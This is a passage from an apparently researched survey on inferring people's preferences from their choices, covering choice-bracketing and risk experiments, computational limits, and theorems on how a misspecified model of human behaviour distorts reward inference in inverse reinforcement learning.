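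The result only concerns guarantees on the worst menus, so it doesn't show that inconsistent people generally do well by their own standards. Many inconsistencies are surely errors. But an observer can't count inconsistency against a person's competence, or consistency in favor of it, without some idea of how hard her problem was.

### How many people bracket narrowly

Ellis and Freeman (2023), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, measured how common narrow bracketing is. Their subjects made five decisions, some of them in two parts, and only the total across the parts counted toward the payoff. In one experiment they invested in risky assets, in another they divided money between two strangers, and in a third they shopped for goods whose cash value the experimenters had fixed.

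Depending on the experiment, 40% to 43% of subjects made choices that narrow bracketing could explain exactly. Between 0% and 15% made choices consistent with *broad bracketing*, which means considering all parts of a decision together, and neither model could explain the rest. After allowing for errors and for how precise each model's predictions are, Ellis and Freeman classify 74% of subjects as narrow bracketers, 13% as broad bracketers and 6% as something in between. These figures come from the July 2023 version of the paper, and other versions differ.

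Their data also show how an observer can misread preferences from average choices. In one part of a decision, subjects divided $16 between two strangers and on average gave them $6.80 and $9.20, as if they cared little about equality. But the narrow bracketers gave $7.75 and $8.25, a nearly equal split. The broad bracketers, about 10% of subjects in this experiment, gave $14 and $2, then gave $0 and $12 in the other part of the same decision, so that each stranger ended up with $14. Both groups cared about equality, but the average concealed this because the narrow bracketers sought it within each part and the broad bracketers sought it across both parts combined.

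Attitudes to risk raise the same difficulty. A person who turns down a small bet with favorable odds is only slightly averse to risk if she considers the bet on its own. If she considers it alongside everything she owns, turning it down implies extreme risk aversion, because the bet hardly changes her wealth.

These experiments don't confirm Camara's theorem, because the problems were far too small. Each had at most two parts, and combining the parts took only addition. In follow-up experiments online, prompting subjects to examine both parts led more of them to do so but had little effect on how many bracketed broadly. About a quarter of the narrow bracketers in one experiment had looked at enough information to bracket broadly and still didn't. Perhaps people carry over a habit that serves them well in larger problems, but the experiments don't test this. Whatever the cause, the experiments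 show that an observer who assumes broad bracketing will be wrong about most people.

### What a finite record of purchases can show

*A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, 2011) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It considers an economist who has a finite list of a shopper's budgets and what she bought with each. As Camara summarizes the result, if any utility function explains the purchases, then a tractable one does too. A utility function is tractable if some algorithm can always find the best affordable bundle in polynomial time. So if the economist already assumes that the shopper maximizes utility, also assuming that her utility function is tractable rules out no further purchases he could observe.

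The two results are compatible because they start from different information. Camara's theorem concerns a person's complete choice rule, which covers every menu, however long. The rule includes her choice between any two lotteries, and these choices determine her utility function except for its zero point and unit. If that function is intractable, no tractable function can take its place. The other result concerns a finite list of purchases, which many utility functions can fit, and only one of them has to be tractable.

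Camara similarly points out that, in his setting, a person can behave optimally on any finite collection of menus by memorizing the answers, and use some fast rule for the rest. We therefore cannot tell from her choices on those menus whether her choice rule is tractable, because tractability depends on how the work grows as menus get longer. The two papers also differ in the kind of choice they study, since the shopper knows exactly what she is buying, while Camara's theorems are about risk.

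An observer who infers preferences always has a finite record, so the result about the shopper fits his situation better than Camara's theorems do until he generalizes beyond that record. Suppose he sees the woman with the fruit tickets take heads for the apple and tails for the orange. That single choice is easy to compute. If he then assumes that she treats all fruits alike, he must also assume that every pair of fruits interacts, and predict that she will hedge perfectly across 40 or 400 of them. The theorem rules out that prediction. He can keep his account of her tastes, but he needs a planner that makes errors on long menus.

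### Errors that grow with difficulty

The theorems are about what happens as problems grow without limit, but people's problems are often small. Laboratory experiments can show whether computational difficulty matters for problems of the size people face. Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts gave people *knapsack problems*, in which the aim is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general.

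Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, use an instance with ten items and a weight limit of 265:

| Item | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 21 |
| B | 141 | 97 |
| C | 46 | 32 |
| D | 30 | 21 |
| E | 74 | 52 |
| F | 105 | 75 |
| G | 119 | 86 |
| H | 160 | 116 |
| I | 59 | 43 |
| J | 71 | 54 |

The items happen to be listed in order of value per unit of weight. A natural shortcut is to go down the list and pack each item until the next one doesn't fit. This gives A, B, C, D and E, with a total value of 322 and a weight of 223, and none of the other items fits in the remaining space. The best set is B, E and H, which weighs exactly 265 and is worth 375.

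The packer could have replaced A, C and D with H. An observer who saw the shortcut's result without knowing the values, and who assumed that she had found the best set, would therefore infer that those three items together are worth at least as much to her as H. In fact they are worth 107 and H is worth 160.

Murawski and Bossaerts measured each instance's difficulty by counting how many items someone would have to choose correctly before the shortcut would complete the best set. This number is 0 if the shortcut works from the start. In the instance above it is 3, because no choice of one or two items leads the shortcut to B, E and H.

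Their participants had 10 to 12 items and five minutes per instance. A computer added up the values and weights as they tried different sets, and they earned more the closer they came to the best value. About 77% of participants found the best set when the difficulty was 0, and about 7% did when it was 4. They put more effort into the harder instances, but not enough to make up for the added difficulty. An earlier study had found the same pattern with the same instances, and later work found that mathematical features of other packing-like problems also predict people's success on them.

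This evidence is less ambiguous than most evidence on mistakes because the screen displayed the items' values, so a wrong answer could not be explained as an unusual taste for item C. It is also a partial answer to the objection that NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, since instances of about the same size differed in difficulty, and errors varied with that difficulty.

In the experiments, however, participants almost never used the full five minutes, and with ten items there were only 1,024 sets to consider. They stopped when they thought they had the answer, or perhaps when they no longer thought it was worth looking. A model of the planner should include whatever made them stop, which the worst-case theory doesn't describe.

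### Lotteries with the risk removed

Unlike a knapsack problem, the question of what a gamble is worth to someone usually has no right answer, and observers have generally treated people's valuations as a matter of taste. People tend to value a 10% chance of winning $25 at more than its average payoff of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than its average payoff of $22.50. With losses the pattern reverses, and they would pay more than $2.50 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25 but less than $22.50 to avoid a 90% chance. Psychologists call this the *fourfold pattern*. People also show *loss aversion*, giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built *prospect theory*, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk, largely around these patterns.

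Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the patterns would persist without risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In one lottery, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing, and the subject would receive the contents of one box opened at random. He then showed the same subjects the same boxes, but told them they would receive the average of all 100, which was $22.50 in this example. Oprea calls this a *deterministic mirror* of the lottery. Anyone who values the mirror at something other than $22.50 is making a mistake, since it involves no risk that could justify a different figure.

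In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and 12 mirrors. Each person was randomly assigned to start with either all the lotteries or all the mirrors. Oprea measured how much a subject valued each set of boxes by offering a choice between the boxes and a sure amount that rose in steps of $1, and recording the amount at which the subject switched from the boxes to the money.

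The two sets of valuations were very similar. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. Subjects who showed the patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% of subjects behaved as a theory based purely on attitudes to risk would predict, showing the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors.

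Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a systematic mistake people make because working out a lottery's value takes effort. He defines complexity as the effort required by the procedure that would give the right answer. The problems are far from intractable, since most adults can multiply $25 by 0.9. Using four boxes instead of 100 made the arithmetic easier but hardly changed the results. Oprea suggests that people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem properly more than the arithmetic itself.

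The patterns in mirrors and lotteries were less similar when he used university students, gave them more training and multiplied the stakes by five. The fourfold pattern was then 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

### Complexity or confusion

In 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalyzed the data and argued for a simpler explanation, that many subjects had not understood the task. The instructions included multiple-choice questions about how the lotteries and mirrors paid, and 75% of subjects got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was its correct value, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory. Simonsohn summarized the argument on the research blog Data Colada.

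Other answers also suggest confusion. About 21% of subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. The rate in earlier studies was about 3%. Even among subjects who had answered every question correctly, 12.4% gave incoherent answers.

Careless answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose a subject answers each question with a random number between $0 and $25. On average she will value everything at $12.50, which is $10 too much for the 10% lottery and $10 too little for the 90% lottery. An observer would conclude that she likes long shots and distrusts likely wins, although her answers contain no information about her tastes. She would make the same errors in lotteries and mirrors, which could account for the correlation between them.

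Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach subjects the rules, and that subjects' error rate fell sharply as they worked through them. Excluding everyone who made even one mistake therefore discards many people who had understood the rules by the time it mattered. He also objects to the use of medians. Among subjects who made no errors, the *mean* valuations of mirrors still depart from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of all deviations go in that direction. The correlation between lottery and mirror valuations also remains among these subjects.

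The point about medians is fair, since a median can be correct while nearly half the subjects err in the same direction. But the three-quarters figure doesn't distinguish Oprea's explanation from carelessness. A number picked at random between $0 and $25 is above $2.50 nine times in ten, so random answers to the 10% lottery would lean toward prospect theory at least as heavily. A better test would have subjects choose between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25, because random answers would then split evenly and couldn't produce the pattern. Data Colada reports that Wu ran an experiment with such choices and found large differences between lotteries and mirrors. Subjects took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the risk was real, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

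In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts Oprea's basic finding but disputes what follows from it. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky never thought the patterns were rational and never confined them to risk. They derived the patterns from general features of perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature by comparison with what they are used to. Wakker therefore argues that finding the same patterns without risk supports prospect theory. In his reply to Data Colada, Oprea also denies rejecting prospect theory as a description of behavior.

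Much of this disagreement is about the word "preference." Oprea uses it for the ranking that matters to a person's welfare, while Wakker, like most economists, uses it for whatever ranking her choices reveal. The two views have nearly the same consequence for preference inference. Both men hold that the patterns are irrational, and if they are right, the patterns belong in the planner and not in the reward function. Wakker cites his earlier work, which used prospect theory to remove the distortions from people's stated choices and recover their underlying tastes.

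### A larger test

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran new experiments with more than 4,000 subjects. Like Oprea, they compared risky choices with similar choices that involve no risk, though they did not repeat Oprea's valuations exactly. They studied people's reluctance to take small gambles and the *common ratio effect*, in which a preference between two gambles flips when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. For example, someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30.

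Both patterns at first appeared in the risk-free tasks too. To deal with confusion, Bernheim and colleagues then emphasized to some subjects that these tasks involved no risk, and checked which tasks each subject had understood. With either method, the patterns remained strong in the risky choices and became much weaker in the risk-free ones. The researchers attribute the patterns that remained in the risk-free tasks to causes that don't imply mistakes in the risky choices.

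This is strong evidence against the claim that attitudes to risk are mostly mistakes caused by complexity. But some people do misjudge the value of a sure payment when it comes in many pieces, and their errors can look like attitudes to risk. Even among people who understood the task, lottery choices may still not reveal what they want, because some mistakes could arise only when risk is present, and a comparison with risk-free tasks would miss them.

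Confusion doesn't explain every error. In the risk-free tasks, where Bernheim and colleagues could tell which choices were objectively worse, a substantial share of the bad choices came from subjects whose answers showed no sign of misunderstanding. An observer who discarded every choice made in confusion would still have some that don't match what people want.

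## Mathematical results on how a wrong model distorts inferred preferences

People's choices depart from what they want in more ways than any observer could list, so every model of a person will be wrong to some degree. The argument from tractability assumes that a wrong model distorts the inferred preferences, but the size of the distortion also matters. If small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward function, an observer could start with a rough model and improve it gradually. But if tiny errors could cause enormous ones, even a very good account of human limits might not be good enough. Researchers have proved theorems that support each possibility.

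### Measuring the two errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a bound on the error in the inferred reward function that depends on the error in the model. They describe a reward function by one or more numbers, its parameters, and measure its error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. The example of the two routes to work has one parameter, which is how much more the woman values the shortcut than the main road. If the true value is 1.39 and the observer infers −1.39, the error is about 7.7.

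They measure the model's error by the *KL divergence* between what the person does and what the model predicts she would do, given her true reward function:

KL = Σ P_real(a) × ln(P_real(a) / P_model(a))

The sum runs over the available actions. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities match, and very large if she often does things to which the model gives almost no probability. Suppose the shortcut comes to mind on only one morning in four, so she takes the main road 80% of the time even though she values the shortcut 1.39 more than the main road. Given that preference, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that she takes the main road only 20% of the time. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln(1/4), or about 0.83.

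A person usually visits many states, so Hong and colleagues combine the divergences in two ways. The stricter measure takes the largest divergence in any state under any possible reward function. The more lenient one averages the divergences over the states the person visits, using only her true reward function.

### A tiny error in the model and a huge error in the reward

The first theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. Hong and colleagues proved that for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model's, even by the strict measure, but whose inferred reward function is wrong by more than half the largest possible squared error. The recorded actions are also the ones that person is most likely to take, so the observer can't obviously blame bad luck.

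Their example works like a slider that a person can set anywhere from 0 to 1. She likes low settings if her reward parameter is near 0 and high settings if it is near 1. The observer sees her choose 1 once and infers that her parameter is near 1. Her parameter is actually near 0, but she has a quirk that makes every setting within a tiny interval at the top a billion times as likely as it would otherwise be. If the interval is a trillionth of the slider's length, she lands in it less than once in a thousand tries, and the divergence between her behavior and the observer's model of her is only about 0.01. Each setting inside the interval is still more likely than any setting outside it.

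The general proof puts a quirk like this around every recorded action. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's oddities would have to coincide exactly with what the observer recorded. The observer of the slider would also soon discover his mistake if he kept watching, since nearly all the person's other choices would be ordinary for someone who likes low settings.

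### When small errors stay small

The second theorem is more hopeful, but it requires a condition called *strong log-concavity*. The logarithm of an action's probability, graphed against the reward parameter, must bend downward everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. Such a curve has a single peak, so the fit gets steadily worse as the observer moves away from the best-fitting reward function. If the curve had two peaks or a long flat stretch, very different reward functions could fit almost equally well, and a slight error in the model could lead the observer to infer a very different one.

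Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her prefer vanilla. Most simple choices satisfy this condition, but choices that require planning can violate it. In their example of a grid with nine cells, going up from the center is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. The person in the grid example plans almost perfectly, so the condition can fail without any human limitation.

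Where the condition holds, they proved that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

In the route example, if the observer considers only preferences between −2 and 2, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 has a c of about 0.105, so 2/c is about 19. If the shortcut comes to mind on 95% of mornings, the woman takes it 76% of the time, but the model predicts 80%. The divergence is 0.0048. By the theorem, the squared error is at most 0.091, so the inferred preference is within 0.30 of the truth. The actual error is 0.23.

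If the shortcut comes to mind on one morning in four, the divergence of 0.83 gives a bound of 15.8 on the squared error. The largest squared error possible in this range is 16, so the theorem holds but barely limits the observer's error, and he still gets her preference backward.

The published proof assumes log-concavity for both the person's real planner and the assumed model, but with unlimited data, assuming it for the model alone is enough. The divergence measures how badly the model fits her behavior under each possible reward function. Under her true reward function, this misfit equals the model's error. The observer chooses the reward function with the smallest misfit. Because misfit cannot be negative, the smallest misfit is lower than the true reward function's by at most the model's error. Log-concavity makes the misfit grow by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the chosen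 reward function, so the squared distance between the chosen and true reward functions is at most 2/c times the model's error.

This matters because limited attention can easily break the condition for the person. If she thinks of the shortcut on only one morning in four, she takes the main road at least 75% of the time however much she likes the shortcut, so the curve for the main road levels off instead of continuing to bend downward. The bound still holds for an observer who uses the Boltzmann model, but the model's error is too large for the bound to be useful to him.

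### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues also bounded the model's error for two particular biases. One is a false belief about where actions lead, such as underestimating how often a car will skid. The other is short-sightedness, which they represent with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, so a lower γ means less concern for the future. With A actions and rewards no larger than R,

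KL from false beliefs ≤ 2AR / (1 − γ)² × the largest error in her beliefs about any action

KL from short-sightedness ≤ 2AR / ((1 − γ_model)(1 − γ_real)) × |γ_model − γ_real|

Both bounds shrink to zero as the model approaches the truth, but they can be extremely loose before that. For example, the second bound is 500 when there are five actions, rewards are at most 3, the real discount factor is 0.97 and the assumed one is 0.98. A divergence of 0.83 was enough to reverse the woman's preference between two roads.

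Simulations gave better results than these bounds suggest. In one set, a simulated person moved around one of three small grids with lava in them, and 30% of the time she went in a direction she hadn't chosen. She could try for a distant goal or settle for a nearer waypoint worth less. The observer had to infer the goal's value, and assumed that the person was nearly optimal and had correct beliefs. In fact, some people underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint too readily. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value grew with the error in the observer's model of the person, but less than proportionally.

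The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. The simulated players either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game.

They then recorded ten real people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. These players generally failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. To represent a gradually improving model, the researchers mixed this imitation policy with a nearly optimal one in varying proportions. The observer located the pad more accurately as the imitation policy's share increased, and small errors in the model never led to a badly wrong inference.

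This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Every model in the sequence contained part of the correct model, and each step added more of it. A psychologist who improves a real model may correct one bias and leave another that had been canceling it out, which could make the inference worse. The observer also had to infer only one number and knew everything else about the reward function. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they set aside the problem that several reward functions can fit the same behavior. They also warn that someone who relied on their bound when log-concavity failed could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

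### Which errors each standard model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) let the reward function assign any number to any step from one state to another. They assume the observer has unlimited data, and they call a model robust to a deviation only if every reward function the observer could infer is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

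They analyzed three assumptions about the planner. The first two are familiar ones, that the person is optimal and that she is Boltzmann-rational. Under the third, the *maximum-entropy model*, she maximizes her reward plus a bonus for keeping her behavior unpredictable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to take this seriously as a model of limited thinking, although it sounds odd as psychology. Someone who might make a mistake may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because less can go wrong on the direct train. The bonus roughly captures this preference for plans that can still work after a mistake.

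| Assumed planner | The best policies come out right if the person | The full ranking comes out right if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | takes all the best actions and no others | (no guarantee, except in a single choice between two actions) |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum-entropy | (no simple description) | fits the model, with any weight on unpredictability |

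The optimal model is therefore not robust to any deviation. The Boltzmann model is much more robust if the observer only wants to know which policies are best. The person's errors can then follow any pattern, as long as she takes the best action more often than any other. If the observer wants the full ranking of policies, the model can be wrong only about β, which scales all the differences in value by the same factor.

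In the route example, the Boltzmann model gets the sign of the woman's preference right if she takes the better road more than half the time. If she prefers the shortcut by 1.39 units, this requires the shortcut to come to mind on more than 62.5% of mornings. Even if it comes to mind on 95% of mornings, the model gets the sign wrong when she prefers the shortcut by less than about 0.105 units, because her lapses make her take the main road more often than the shortcut. The Boltzmann model is therefore not robust to a 5% lapse in attention by Skalse and Abate's definition. However, at the earlier value of 0.1 units per minute saved, choosing the wrong road would be no worse for her than about one extra minute of driving.

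### From right or wrong to how wrong

The 2023 paper's test fails every near miss, so it left open what happens when the model is almost right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced the test with a distance between reward functions. The distance, called STARC, removes the parts of each reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies, rescales what remains to a standard size, and compares the results. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the distance is small, the person is guaranteed to lose only a small share of what is at stake for her when one reward function is optimized instead of the other.

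The squared distance that Hong and colleagues used doesn't provide this guarantee. If an observer of the two routes mistakenly halves β, he infers a preference of 2.77 instead of 1.39. His squared error is 1.9, but he ranks the routes correctly, and the STARC distance is 0. If he infers −0.05 instead of 0.05, his squared error is only 0.01, but he ranks them backward, and the STARC distance is 1.

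Using this measure, Skalse and Abate proved that no model in which behavior varies continuously with the reward function is robust to small changes in behavior. However small the changes, some reward functions could be inferred almost completely reversed. As with the 5% lapse in attention, this is because someone who is nearly indifferent behaves almost the same whichever option she slightly prefers. Considering only reward functions with large values doesn't help, because large rewards can offset one another and still leave her nearly indifferent.

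An observer may have good reason to think that a person isn't close to indifferent, which makes this result less worrying. Skalse and Abate accept that assumptions about the person's true reward function could rule out their counterexamples. Two of their other results are harder to avoid this way.

### Rewards that cancel out

The first concerns the discount factor. Suppose a woman can stop at a gym on her way home, and we add a reward of 0.98x at the moment she turns off the road and subtract x from her reward one step later. If her discount factor is 0.98, the later loss counts for 0.98x, so the two changes cancel and her behavior is the same whatever the value of x.

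Now suppose the observer thinks her discount factor is 0.99. By his calculation the changes don't cancel, and stopping at the gym loses 0.01x in value. With x = 1,000 the loss is 10 units, which could easily decide whether he thinks she should stop. Her behavior is the same with or without these changes, so he can't infer a reward function that is close to the truth in both cases. If the gap between the discount factors is smaller, a larger x produces the same loss. Skalse and Abate proved that in any environment where actions matter, any error in the discount factor, however small, allows a STARC distance of 0.5 or more.

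The second result concerns an observer's wrong beliefs about where actions lead. For example, a road might be clear half the time and jammed half the time. One person gains 10 units on a clear road and loses 10 in a jam, and another has the opposite tastes. On average the road is worth 0 to both, so both treat it alike. An observer who believes the road is clear 60% of the time calculates that it is worth 2 to the first person and −2 to the second. Multiplying the rewards can make this difference arbitrarily large. The theorem applies even if the observer is wrong about only one action in one state.

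Skalse and Abate argue that the problem arises even when the person being observed has sensible tastes and doesn't love traffic jams. Every true reward function has a misleading alternative that fits the same behavior, so the observer has to rule out these alternatives without ruling out the true function. Sometimes he can do this. If he knew that only one step in the whole environment carried any reward, there would be nothing to cancel, and an error in the discount factor would do no harm, but few human goals are that simple.

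### Why the results disagree

Hong and colleagues bound the harm from a wrong discount factor, while Skalse and Abate show that the harm has no useful limit. Both results are correct because the bound assumes log-concavity, which excludes the rewards that cancel out. If the observer can change x without changing the behavior his model predicts, the curve is flat in that direction. Then c is zero and 2/c is infinite, so the bound no longer limits the harm. The grid and Lunar Lander experiments avoided this problem because the observer knew everything about the reward function except one number.

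Skalse and Abate criticize the optimistic results, pointing out that most real behavior fits more than one reward function and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. Skalse and Abate's own definition is also demanding, because a single bad case among all conceivable reward functions counts as a failure. They discuss a version that requires only a good result with high probability. This seems closer to what an observer needs, but the observer would have to know which reward functions are likely.

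Both groups agree that an inferred reward function may perform badly in a new environment. Hong and colleagues say that use in new environments is the main reason to infer a reward function instead of just copying the person's behavior, but they give no bound on how well it would perform there, because some environments greatly magnify small errors. Skalse and Abate proved that transfer can fail even with a perfect model of the person. As long as the environment stays the same, the reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational person's behavior all rank policies the same way, so it doesn't matter which of them the observer picks. If roadworks then change how often the road is jammed, the person who likes clear roads and the one who likes jams will want different things, and the observer can't tell them apart from their earlier behavior. Changing where the journey starts does no harm as long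 as the roads and the discount factor stay the same.

### Where computational limits fall

The optimistic theorem works well for occasional lapses. If someone forgets an option one day in twenty, her choices change slightly, and so does the preference inferred from them. More serious limits, such as narrow choice bracketing, can cause errors far too large for the theorem to be useful.

Limits on planning are more worrying, because they resemble the errors to which Skalse and Abate found inference most sensitive. A person who plans only a few steps ahead acts much like someone with a low discount factor, and a person with a simplified mental map has false beliefs about where her actions lead. One of the planners that Skalse and Abate (2024) studied in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives full weight to every reward within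 a fixed number of steps and none to later rewards. Even if an observer knows that number, the planner's behavior generally doesn't reveal enough to work out the best policy for someone who looks further ahead. This is a problem if the observer wants to help a person plan better than she can alone. Skalse and Abate left open how much worse inference gets when the observer is wrong about how the person discounts.

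The lenient measure of model error weights each state by how often the person is in it, so a model that is accurate on easy, everyday choices scores well even if it is badly wrong about rare, hard ones. An observer who used such a model to interpret a choice as hard as the worst knapsack problems would be relying on it where it is least accurate.

The natural remedy is to include the person's limits in the model, which can work very well if the observer knows them exactly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example where a person judging computer code fails to notice a security flaw. The observer can still work out what she values if he knows what she believed about each piece of code.

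A more realistic model can also be more fragile if the observer knows the limits only roughly. Suppose he correctly recognizes that the shortcut doesn't always come to mind, but assumes it does on 25% of mornings when the true figure is 30%. With a real preference of 1.39, the woman takes the shortcut 24% of the time, and he infers a preference of 3.18. His model's error is 0.0048, the same as when the observer using the Boltzmann model overlooked a 5% lapse in attention. But his error about her preference is nearly eight times as large as in that case, because under his model, strengthening an already strong preference barely changes how often she takes the shortcut.

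He still does better than someone who applies the Boltzmann model to the same record, infers −1.15 and gets the preference backward. But he needs to know quite precisely how often she thinks of the shortcut, and he can't learn that from her choices between the two roads. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups' work as evidence that inference can be highly brittle when the model is wrong, and proposes learning how people behave from tasks where the observer already knows what they want.

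## Experiments on preferences inferred under a wrong model

Most theorems about wrong models concern worst cases. Experiments give a better idea of what usually happens, at least in the simple tasks researchers can set up.

### Misreading ordinary behavior

In a 2017 essay, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans collected everyday examples of how an observer can misread someone's preferences. A woman travels to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes she knew the opening hours, he infers that she wanted a walk rather than a drink. Another woman keeps forgetting her password and resetting it, and an observer with no model of forgetting may infer that she wants to keep resetting it. If an observer wrongly believes that someone could have taken an action, he may infer that she strongly prefers not to take it. Of these examples, only the forgotten password involves a limit of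 the person's own mind.

Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is a simulated procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the task lowers her utility by 1 unit, and finishing it earns her a reward that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. She leaves it until the last day. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never, so an observer who thinks Alice is nearly optimal takes each idle day as evidence that finishing is worth less than 1 unit to her. After six days he is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, his estimate returns to roughly where it began, because he can explain her behavior only by supposing that she acts largely at random. A second observer, who allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to give immediate drawbacks and benefits far more weight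 than slightly later ones, never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

Long-term plans can mislead even an observer who predicts behavior well. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring work will be right on 99 days out of 100. Another observer might understand her goal but mispredict two of the days, and a system that keeps whichever model predicts best would keep the wrong one. One reply is that the details of her work might reveal her goal, for instance if she studied only the chapters on the exam. Steinhardt and Evans think this reply is reasonable but don't rely on it, because simple models have sometimes predicted better than ones that seemed closer to the underlying mechanism. For example, language models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted it better than models built on grammar.

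### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage for eight kinds of bias. They wrote each one as a change to the *Bellman equation*, which gives the value V(s) of being in state s for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′) × (r + γ·V(s′))

The sum runs over the states s′ that the action might lead to. P(s′) is the probability of reaching each one, r is the reward for the step, and γ is the discount factor. For example, the value of being at a junction is the reward for taking the best turn plus the discounted value of where that turn leads, averaged over the possible outcomes.

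Because V appears on both sides, a planner solves the equation in rounds. She starts by valuing every state at zero, calculates the right-hand side for each state, uses the results as the new values, and repeats this until the values stop changing. After n rounds, her values account for rewards up to n steps ahead.

| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | Better actions become likelier, not certain | Random error (the Boltzmann model) |
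| P(s′) | Differences between probabilities grow or shrink | Illusion of control, or its opposite |
| P(s′) | Good outcomes seem likelier, or bad ones do | Optimism or pessimism |
| r | Large rewards shrink, and losses can count for more than gains | Prospect bias |
| + | The largest single reward replaces the total | Attention to extremes |
| γ | The discount factor falls | Short-sightedness |
| γ | Discounting is steep at first and gentler later | Hyperbolic discounting |
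| Number of rounds | The planner stops after h rounds | Short planning horizon |

Only the short planning horizon is clearly a computational limit. Each additional round of planning adds work, and someone who stops after h rounds ignores everything more than h steps away. A low discount factor produces similar behavior, but it could also reflect a lack of interest in the future. Random error might come from hurried thinking, although the formula doesn't represent the skipped thinking. An extreme illusion of control would save effort, since a planner who treats the most likely outcome as certain follows only one outcome per action. Optimism saves no effort, because the planner has to work out how good an outcome is before exaggerating its probability.

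Chan and colleagues placed simulated people with these biases in 20 small random environments. Each environment had ten states with two actions per state, and each action led by chance to one of two states. Three states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched a person make 3, 15 or 30 moves and calculated the exact probability of each candidate.

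They scored the observer by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability he gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and an observer who was certain of the truth would score 0. If he gave all 64 candidates the same probability, he would score ln 64, or 4.16. If he was confidently wrong and gave the truth a probability of one in a thousand, he would do worse, scoring 6.91.

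### Sometimes worse than no inference

The observer did very badly when he treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, in some cases worse than if he had made no inference at all. Some biases were harder to learn from than others even under the correct model, but these differences were small compared with the harm from using the wrong model.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the cause with a five-by-five grid that contains two rewards. A person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the nearer reward because the farther one is more than four steps away. The observer assumes that she considered both, and infers that the nearer one can't be worth much less than the farther one. He makes the same mistake as the observer of the forgotten shortcut, though here her limited planning leads to it.

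In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength still learned far more than one who used the Boltzmann model. An observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, assuming a low discount factor for someone with a short planning horizon or the other way round, also did better than one who used the Boltzmann model. This is encouraging for the use of computational limits, because a psychologist may well know that people plan only a short way ahead without knowing exactly how far.

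Chan and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem that any error in the discount factor can ruin an inference. But the theorem's counterexamples need large rewards that cancel each other out, and an environment with three rewards of four possible sizes has little room for them. The observer also knew exactly where each action might lead. The result therefore supports approximate models mainly for an observer who already has a good idea of what the person might want.

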